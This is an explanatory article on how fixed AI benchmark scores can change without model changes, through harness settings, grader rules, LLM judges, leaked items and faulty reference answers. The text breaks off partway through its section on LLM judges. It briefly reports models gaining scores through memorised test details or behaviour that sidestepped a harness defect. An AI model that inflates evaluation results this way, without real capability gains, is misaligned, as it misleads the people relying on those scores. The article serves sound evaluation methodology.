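# Exact-Match and LLM-Judge Grading in Fixed Test Suites: When a Change in Score Is a Change in the Model

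## What can move the score of a fixed test suite besides the model?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, each stored with a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, that developers and outside evaluators use to measure language models. When a team runs each new model on the same items and stored answers, the set becomes a frozen suite, and the record of scores over time is a board. Product teams keep private boards to catch regressions and decide whether to adopt a new model. Research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, publish theirs. People usually read a rising line on a board as models getting better, which assumes that only the model changed between two points.

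### One item, from question to board

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks. Each item has a question, four options and a reference answer (the answer stored as correct). The harness is the set of prompts, settings, tools and code that puts the items to the candidate model (the model under test) and collects its responses. It wraps each question in a template and sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and finds four different templates, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

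The harness sends the finished prompt to a served model, meaning trained weights running on some company's machines. The same weights can give different results on different machines. When Epoch AI ran several open models through a range of providers, some providers cut responses short or returned nothing, and one never received the setting that controls how long the model reasons. The test counted persistent connection errors as wrong answers, so a provider's traffic limits could lower a model's score on science questions.

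The model returns a response, often several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a letter, and the grader turns it into a mark. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is usually a few lines of code that search for the letter, compare it with the reference answer and record a 1 or a 0. The board shows the average of those marks. Definitions of the harness vary, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes the grading code in it. Treating the harness and the grader separately makes it easier to ask which of them changed.

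A "frozen" test suite normally fixes the questions and the reference answers, and often nothing else. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran twelve open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 harness configurations of the kind evaluators use. The configurations differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the code read the answer from the model's text or picked the option to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89% with no change to its weights. The choice between reading text and comparing likelihoods, which the suite itself leaves open, changed scores the most, so a team that always reads generated text should not expect swings of that size.

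### Rules, programs and judges

Exact match, the oldest and strictest kind of grading, marks a response correct only if the extracted and normalised answer equals the reference answer. Normalising removes differences that the evaluator has declared irrelevant, preferably before seeing any results. Raschka's example is ignoring capital letters, so that "madison" matches "Madison".

Exact match is one kind of deterministic grader, a rule or program that always gives the same mark to the same response. Other kinds include numerical comparisons with a tolerance and suites of unit tests, which are small programs that run the candidate model's code and check what it does. Deterministic graders are cheap to run and easy to audit, but they can repeat the same mistake every time. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had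 "96.124991…", and it would have rejected that answer on every run.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to mark another model's response. Evaluators use it in three ways:

- Marking against a reference answer. The judge receives the question, the response and the stored answer, and decides whether the two answers agree in substance. This is the closest substitute for exact match.
- Marking against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This suits tasks with no single right answer, such as a summary that should be faithful to its source and cover the main points.
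- Choosing between two responses to the same prompt. The result is a win rate, which depends on the opponent as well as on the candidate model.

Every grader makes two kinds of mistake, and evaluators need a number for each. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the grader marks correct. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks incorrect. "Truly" here means by the verdict of a careful expert who has the right answer in hand. Take an invented grader and 500 responses:

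| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 340 | 10 | 350 |
| Marked incorrect | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Sensitivity is 340 out of 400, or 85%, and specificity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The board shows 350 out of 500, or 70%, although the model answered 80% of the items correctly.

### Six explanations for a four-point rise

Suppose one model scores 70% on a frozen suite of 500 items and its successor scores 74%. The successor's answers were marked correct on 370 items and the older model's on 350, a net gain of 20. At least six things could account for this gain, alone or together.

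- The successor is better at the kind of task in the suite.
- Chance favoured it. Models that sample their words answer differently from run to run. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), three identical runs of one model gave averages within 0.4 points of each other, while the score on a single task moved by 5.9 points on average between two runs.
- It writes its answers in a different format. If the successor also gets exactly 400 items right, but states its final answers in the shape the grader expects, sensitivity might rise from 85% to 90%. The grader then passes 360 correct responses and the same 10 incorrect ones, which makes 370, or 74%.
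- Someone altered the harness: a new prompt, a longer time limit, another provider.
- Test items leaked into the successor's training data.
- Someone changed the grader, by loosening a matching rule, say, or by moving to a newer judge model. As Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out, a judge's score can then move while the responses stay exactly as they were.

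The same causes can also hide progress. If the model improved by six points and a harness fault lowered the score by two, the result would be the same 74%.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the harness, but its effects can be large for agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools, because the harness supplies the tools and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Hardware can also change the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers kept the model, harness and tasks constant on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. Success rates were 6 points higher with the most generous allocation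 than with the tightest, partly because strict memory limits killed some runs midway. Ample memory also let the model use approaches that had been out of reach.

Other measurements suggest that the harness matters less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that swapping one production harness for another changes about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many agent benchmarks, the range of scores due to the model is 5.2 times the range due to the harness.

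These results conflict less than they seem to. When a comparison includes both strong and weak models, the model will always seem to matter far more than the harness. But successive versions on a leaderboard differ by only a few points, and the harness can shift a particular model's score by that much. In *InfoOrgBench*, most models' scores moved by 2.3 points or less across harnesses, but Claude Haiku 4.5's moved by 5.3. If a score rises by four points, knowing that the harness usually matters little is weak reassurance unless someone has checked that the harness stayed the same.

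### Leaked items and wrong reference answers

Two of the troubles with a frozen suite lie upstream of grading, and replacing the grader cures neither.

The first is leakage. If a candidate model saw an item and its answer in training, it may produce the right answer from memory. Exact match and an LLM judge would both be right to mark the response correct, so the error lies in what people infer from the mark. Frozen suites are especially exposed because the longer public items stay in use, the more likely they are to end up in later training sets.

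*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case. The researchers gave four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write more questions from the same test, with their answers, though none of them appeared in its input. Over the whole probe, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, together with their reference solutions. In one, it kept a typo from the original. When the researchers gave every leaked item zero credit, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This adjustment is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The model's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is therefore not a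 measure of its programming skill, but the ranking on unadjusted scores is hardly more reliable.

Detecting a leak does not show how many points it added, so Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect directly. The study used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four candidate values and nothing in the public text to show which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not. A program graded the resulting code by running it and checking its output, so the grade did not depend on wording. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming setting, and by nearly as much when Singh paraphrased the tasks. Rewording old items is therefore a poor defence. The size of these gains does not carry over to an ordinary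 suite, because the unexposed versions could only guess, at about 25% accuracy, whereas a capable model would get many leaked real questions right anyway.

The second problem is a wrong reference answer, or a question so ambiguous that no single answer is right. If the reference answer is wrong, exact match will fail a correct response, and a judge given the same reference will tend to fail it too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review items from six physics benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they kept the same LLM judge and corrected only the questions and reference answers. They repaired 29 of the 50 items and dropped one more, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Across all six benchmarks, the reviewers attributed 194 of 308 apparent model errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader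 and 19 to the model. For four of the six, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Such questions are more likely to be broken, so the proportions do not describe errors in general.

Even careful authors can underestimate how many of their test items contain errors. For FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Epoch AI first reported from a second review of a sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Broader suites appear to have lower error rates. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. At that rate, a 500-item suite would contain about 32 faulty items, more than the 20 that separate the two models in the example.

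Faulty items compress the gap between two models at the top of the scale, though they do not create a gap by themselves, because both models face the same items. A stronger model gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed item more often but gets no credit for it. Near the ceiling, few other errors remain. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the older benchmarks it re-examined, bad labels or bad questions caused the majority of recorded errors. Leakage makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the key earns credit for the wrong answers in it. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses this as a warning sign by looking for models that agree suspiciously often with labels that appear to be mistaken.

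### Score, behaviour and capability

"The model went from 70% to 74%" can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

A change in grading can move the score even when the model's outputs stay the same. In *AuditKIT* (2026), three models labelled the sentiment of 100 short texts. Adding a step that extracted the label from the surrounding words made the lowest-scoring model competitive with the others, although the outputs had not changed.

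A model's behaviour has changed if the successor responds differently to the same inputs. Comparing stored responses can reveal this directly, provided that the harness stayed the same. A change in behaviour may still have little to do with ability. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model had started adding a row limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After the engineer fixed the defect, much of the apparent improvement disappeared.

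Most readers of a leaderboard care about whether the model's capability changed, meaning that the successor can now do more of the kind of work the items represent, including work outside the suite. Evidence for this has to come partly from outside the suite, for instance from fresh or altered items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test on 89 coding tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code, where Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

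A score can also understate a model's capability. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the same graders and scoring criteria apply to every model under comparison. The guidance says evaluators should hold the prompt constant if they want to know how two models respond to it, but may need to prompt the models differently if they want to know what each can do at its best, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. Scores from a leaderboard that has used the same prompt for two years are therefore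 good evidence of how models behave under that prompt, but they may understate what the newest model can do.

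## How does exact-match grading work, and when does it show a change that did not happen?

An exact-match grader extracts the answer from the response, normalises it, and compares the result with the reference answer. A correct response can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the reference answer is 3/4, and the grader takes whatever follows "Final answer:", removes spaces and a closing full stop, and compares the resulting string with "3/4". All four responses below are correct, but only the first gets credit.

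| End of the response | Extracted | Normalised | Mark | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer: 3/4. | 3/4. | 3/4 | 1 | none |
| So the probability is 3/4. | nothing | nothing | 0 | extraction |
| Final answer: `**3/4**` | `**3/4**` | `**3/4**` | 0 | normalisation |
| Final answer: 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | comparison |

The asterisks in the third response are the usual way of marking bold type, and a rule that strips them would make the response match. Converting both answers to numbers would make the fourth match. The evaluator chooses whether to apply each of these rules, so two teams that both report "exact match" may have applied different ones.

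### Choices inside the three steps

Extraction usually relies on regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the standard code first looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries looser patterns and may take the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response. *ABCD* (2026) adapts this code and picks an option at random when no pattern matches. With ten options, a response that matches no pattern then has a one-in-ten chance of being marked correct, and the grader is deterministic only if the random seed is fixed. Most models in that study matched the first pattern in over 95% of their outputs, so the fallbacks have little effect on their scores.

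The rules for extracting an answer from a response matter a great deal for the occasional model that writes differently. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one benchmark, the prompt asks for a severity code on the last line, but the grading code takes the last severity code anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code. Another benchmark's grader takes the first option letter it finds, which works poorly when a model explains itself before answering.

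In a third case, the harness allowed GPT-5.4 five tokens (word fragments) per response, but the provider's minimum was 16, so every request failed. The grader treated the error messages as answers and searched them for option letters. A few happened to be correct, so the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Some evaluators use a language model to extract the answer from each response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first applies five patterns to each multiple-choice response, then has GPT-4o mini extract an answer from the same response, and uses GPT-4o mini's answer whenever it gives one. The extracted answer is still graded against an answer key, but the score now also depends on a second model, which may change.

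A model's score can depend on how strictly its responses are compared with the reference answers. RedSage-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, reports three metrics on the same responses without identifying one as official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, which checks only the start of the response. That gap is the extreme case; across the eight models whose scores changed with the extraction rule, the median effect was 1.3 points.

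Finally, the score depends on how the grader treats responses that yield no answer. On one CTI-Bench task, the released code leaves them out of the average. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of the 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as failures gives 0.2%.

### Checking mathematics

Comparing strings works badly for mathematics, where one answer has many correct forms. A symbolic checker converts both answers into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used such a checker for the hardest problems on its Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists the ways it failed. The three steps are the same as before:

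- Extraction. Models had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The checker found nothing in responses that put the answer in a box, as many models do, or that introduced it in other words.
- Conversion, which takes the place of normalising. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, could not read matrices, unions of intervals or a percent sign. It cut the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 down to 0.
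- Comparison. The checker did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3, or "k = 1" for 1.

Math-Verify, the replacement, handles all of these, but no list of rules is complete. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Verify and two other checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct responses, and 78% on the hardest dataset. In general science, they recognised less than 60%. The researchers point out that rules struggle with answers that are equivalent only in context, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

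Rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so their scores are usually too low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The audit also found a rule that wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance proportional to the size of the answer would have this effect, which would be harmless for a physical measurement but wrong for a counting problem.

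### A constant rule with a changing error rate

The share of correct responses that a grading rule rejects depends on how each model writes, so the rule can change the order of the models. If it rejected 14% of correct responses from every model, scores would be too low and gaps a little too small, but the order would stay the same.

The clearest measurements come from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), who graded 36 open models on 15 tasks in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which they extracted with regular expressions. They then graded multiple choice by exact match and mathematics with Math-Verify. They treated a large language model's verdicts as the true marks, and these agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 annotations. The table gives the rule-based score minus the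 true accuracy, in percentage points, for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families.

| Model | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −5.4 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | −30.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −12.0 | −3.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −10.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −11.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −10.8 | +0.1 |

A team that moves from Llama-3 8B to Llama-3 70B and compares their exact-match scores would miss 25 points of the improvement in mathematics and see 22 points of improvement on multiple choice that did not happen. The grader, the items and the two models are the same in both cases. A team that moves from the small Gemma to the large one would see almost exactly the true difference, but the first team could not tell from its scores that its own comparison was less accurate.

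The causes differ too. Llama-3 70B ignored the requested format in more than 60% of its mathematics responses, so extraction failed. Qwen-3 32B nearly always followed the format on multiple choice but lost its points when the extracted answers were compared with the reference answers, which dropped it about 18 places among the 36 models. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a similar change in ranking on MMLU, where Gemma-3-27B scored above Qwen-3-32B when answers were graded with regular expressions but below it when people graded them.

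Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify recognised a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. They argue that this happens because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which rule-based graders handle worst. On a leaderboard that runs for years, such a grader would increasingly understate progress.

Better answer extraction does not always change a ranking much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the extraction of answers on Korean test questions, regraded the responses, and found the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Many of the failures were responses that contained no valid answer to extract. Even a high rank correlation allows a few closely ranked models to swap places, however, and this matters most when comparing two successive versions of one model. Format problems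 are therefore worth checking for, but should not be assumed to explain every surprising score. A later section works through the simple algebra of how unequal error rates distort a difference in scores.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard, now retired, ranked thousands of open models on the same tests. At least three times, its scores changed substantially while the models stayed the same.

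In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three implementations of MMLU. The original code chose whichever of the four option letters the model rated most probable. HELM, a suite from Stanford, took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary and gave no credit if it was not the right letter. The leaderboard used code from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, each a letter followed by its text. The prompts also differed slightly.

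LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's code, which the leaderboard used. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so it was ahead of LLaMA-65B on the leaderboard but well behind with the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model, scored higher with EleutherAI's code than with the other two, and it trailed LLaMA-65B by about 15 points on the leaderboard, compared with about 38 with HELM. Hugging Face then adopted an updated version of EleutherAI's code that matched the original, and had to rerun every model.

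In July 2024 a user asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the strongest open models of its day, had scored only 2.72% on the leaderboard's hardest mathematics test. Some months later the leaderboard showed 31%. Another user, MaziyarPanahi, noticed in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that the published item-by-item results still gave a much lower figure, and asked which was right. The maintainers replied that Meta had helped them find a fault in how the code parsed answers. They had re-extracted the answers from the same responses and recomputed the average, but had forgotten to update the item-by-item files. The 28-point rise therefore came entirely from the change in the grader.

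That repair was only partial. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average model was credited with 61 more of the test's 1,324 problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Gains varied widely. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs because they usually boxed their answers, which the old checker could not read. On some algebra subsets a few models rose by nearly 90 points. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged several tests, some models climbed 200 places or more, although the top four kept their positions.

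Before the repair, a DeepSeek model and an equally able model from another family would have had very different mathematics scores. Much of the gap arose because the two models put their answers in different places.

The same error can occur when comparing one model before and after training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examines seven papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. It argues that most of them mismeasured the model's performance before this training. One paper reported a starting score of 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while other evaluations found about 64%. Rewarding the model only for the format of its answers raised its score by 16.4 points, close to the 15 points by which the paper had apparently underrated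 it at the start. We would expect this if training mostly taught the model to write answers that the grader could read.

A reader objected that the other evaluations might use a more generous setup, which would add 15 points both before and after training and leave the gain unchanged. The reply agreed that the right test is to run both versions of the model through the same setup, but the trained versions had not been released for most of the papers. The gains are therefore doubtful, though nobody has shown them to be false.

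### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In July 2023, many users believed that it had deteriorated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which put the same questions to the March and June versions and reported steep falls in programming and mathematics. Within days, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither result showed a loss of ability. The programming result came from a fault in grading, but the mathematics result had a different cause.

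To test programming, Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, asked for "the code only", and submitted each response unedited to the site's automatic grader. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in the marks that make a chat window display it as code, and the program would not run with them included. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had penalized the model for formatting meant to be helpful.

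Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and stripped the extra text before submitting the code:

| | March, as written | June, as written | March, code only | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

The fall of 42 points became a rise of 18. On 50 problems, that rise is nine more solved, which is weak evidence of improvement, but there is no longer evidence of decline. The original score was misleading only as a measure of programming skill. It reflected a real change, because the model had stopped following an instruction that it used to follow. A company that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program would have seen its product break in June.

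In another test in the revised paper, GPT-4 was asked to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote its answer with a capital letter, an even smaller difference in style. A grader that ignored capitals would probably have recorded no change.

Formatting changes can produce false gains too. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4 inside a ready-made agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions, and its exact-match score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March example, the model found the right answer but did not write it in the form the agent's code expected, so the code returned an error. Chen and colleagues do not report how much of the 36.6-point gain came from a drop in such errors.

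In mathematics, the grader was accurate but the questions were poorly chosen. The first version of the paper asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by never doing so. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, the June version scored higher, because it nearly always answered "composite" while the March version nearly always answered "prime". In their view, both versions were guessing.

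The revised paper tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version always guessed "prime", it should have scored about 50%. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. If accuracy on the primes stayed near 97.6%, the March version got about 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right. It could apparently recognize the easy ones, while the June version said "composite" to almost everything and showed no sign of telling primes from composites.

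Performance on this test did get worse, though by less than the first figures suggested. The June version had also stopped working step by step when the prompt told it to, and its average response shrank from 821 characters to 4. These results show that the model's behaviour changed under one prompt, but exact match could not show whether the model had lost the ability.

### Unit tests that fail working code

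Different programs can correctly solve the same task, so graders run the code instead of comparing its text. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software, each task comes with two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the first group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second passes before the fix and should still pass after it. The model must pass both groups without seeing them. Graders no longer have to extract an answer from prose, but the comparison can still go wrong because the tests may require more than the task asks for.

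OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks in 2024 to remove such faults, and published the 500 survivors as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it gave up on that suite too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

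- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of implementation that the task never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`. A model that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. The original programmer had fixed three faults in one go, for example, and the task described only one.
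- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

These proportions come from tasks that a strong model found hard, as with the physics benchmarks, so they do not apply to the whole suite. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the total, and the best published scores had by then reached 80.9%.

A test that requires a name the task never states favors models that saw the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task did not mention. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this suite, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the preceding six months. Memory could explain a good part of that rise, but not necessarily all of it, since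 older models may have solved some of the 31 too. Pass marks alone are not enough to determine how much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. Some of the errors in SWE-bench Pro favour the model. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

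Even if some tasks are broken, a large enough rise in score must include gains on sound tasks. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and all of them went from fail to pass in that time, they would account for 30 of the 57 points, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. With the same share of broken tasks, a rise from 78% to 80% could come entirely from broken ones.

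### What a fixed rule makes possible

Despite these failures, anyone can find out why a deterministic grader gave a particular mark, which is not true of an LLM judge. The import error in OpenAI's example names the missing function. Hugging Face could list the exact expressions that its old checker misread, because running the checker again reproduced every mistake. With a rule-based grader, reading a few dozen rejected responses from each model is often enough to tell whether the model was wrong or wrote a correct answer in an unexpected way.

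Once an evaluator has repaired the grading rule, they can apply it to every stored response. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this kind of experiment from one that requires new responses. If an evaluator changes only the extraction, comparison or averaging and regrades the same responses, any change in the score comes from the change in grading. If the evaluator changes the prompt or the token limit, the model has to answer again, and differences in its new responses can also change the score. The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard regraded stored responses when they raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score from 2.72% to 31%. A later section uses this distinction in a procedure for telling a change in the model from a change in the grader.

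Regrading needs complete responses, which harnesses do not always keep or even produce. RedSage-Bench had models stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning, so it stopped before answering, and no new grading rule could recover an answer from the empty file. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points, but this required a new run, which may be impossible if a model's developer has withdrawn it.

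The grading rule also has to stay fixed. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that details of Math-Verify, one of several mathematics checkers tried for training the Skywork models, changed from one version to the next. A team that updates its software libraries between two models may therefore change its grader without meaning to. Recording the grader's version next to each score takes almost no effort, and if the team has kept the old responses, it can grade them with both versions and read every response whose mark differs.

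## How does an LLM judge grade, and how consistent are its verdicts?

An LLM judge can accept "0.75" when the reference answer is 3/4, without a written rule about decimals. Evaluators no longer need the long lists of patterns that exact match depends on, but the grade now depends on a second model's knowledge and tendencies, and that model may grade the same answer differently when run again.

### From prompt to mark

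A judge's input is a single text containing an instruction, the question, the candidate model's response and sometimes a reference answer. Many evaluators use the grading prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full. The prompt instructs the judge to compare a "predicted answer" with a "gold target" and grade the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It includes worked examples of each grade and rules for awkward cases. For example, a misspelled name passes if it clearly refers to the right person, and if the reference is "120k", "115k" passes but "113k" fails. The prompt ends with the question, the reference, the response and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

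These rules serve the same purpose as normalisation in exact match, but a model has to interpret them, so the wording of the prompt is part of the grader. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges the same ten questions under two prompts that asked for the same decision in different words. The judge's most common verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs.

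A parser, usually a few lines of code, then reads the verdict from the judge's output. It can fail in the same ways as the code that extracts answers from a candidate model. In a pilot study reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the parser found no verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs. The judge had to write an explanation before its verdict, and some explanations reached the 4,096-token limit first. Ayyagari attributes this to loops of repeated text, probably caused by an unusually low limit on reasoning. Requiring a fixed output structure with a separate verdict field removed almost all of the failures.

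Evaluators also have to decide what the code does when it finds no verdict. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better. When the parser could not read a judge's verdict, the code recorded a vote for response A in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the last when a weak judge debated a strong one. Some of that gain may have come from persuasion between the judges, and some from unreadable first verdicts counted as votes for A. The team could not separate the two because they had not saved the raw outputs.

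### Checking an answer and judging quality

Comparing a response with a reference answer is fairly easy for a good model, but weaker ones can fail at it. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) tested 11 language models as judges of answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which human graders almost always agreed. Several judges sometimes rejected answers copied word for word from the reference, and some, notably Llama-2 70B, passed responses that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

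Those models are now old, but even the best of them often accepted answers that were too vague. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the responses that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of the vague ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. The weaker judges mostly erred by passing wrong answers, unlike rule-based graders, which mostly err by rejecting right ones.

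Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the right answer itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which of two responses is objectively correct on problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, agreement with the labels ranged from 65% for Qwen 3 8B to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would give about 50%. On MT-Bench, whose labels record which of two chat responses people preferred, the same judges all fell between 79% and 85%. A judge that cannot solve a problem has trouble telling a correct solution from a plausible wrong one, and a reference answer supplies the knowledge it lacks. Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the models that have one, so some of these judges may do better in ordinary use.

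The judge may also have to set its own standard. When Ayyagari had judges score the same MT-Bench responses from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Nothing in the responses determines which average is right. A detailed rubric reduces the judge's discretion, but words such as "clear" or "complete" still leave much open to interpretation.

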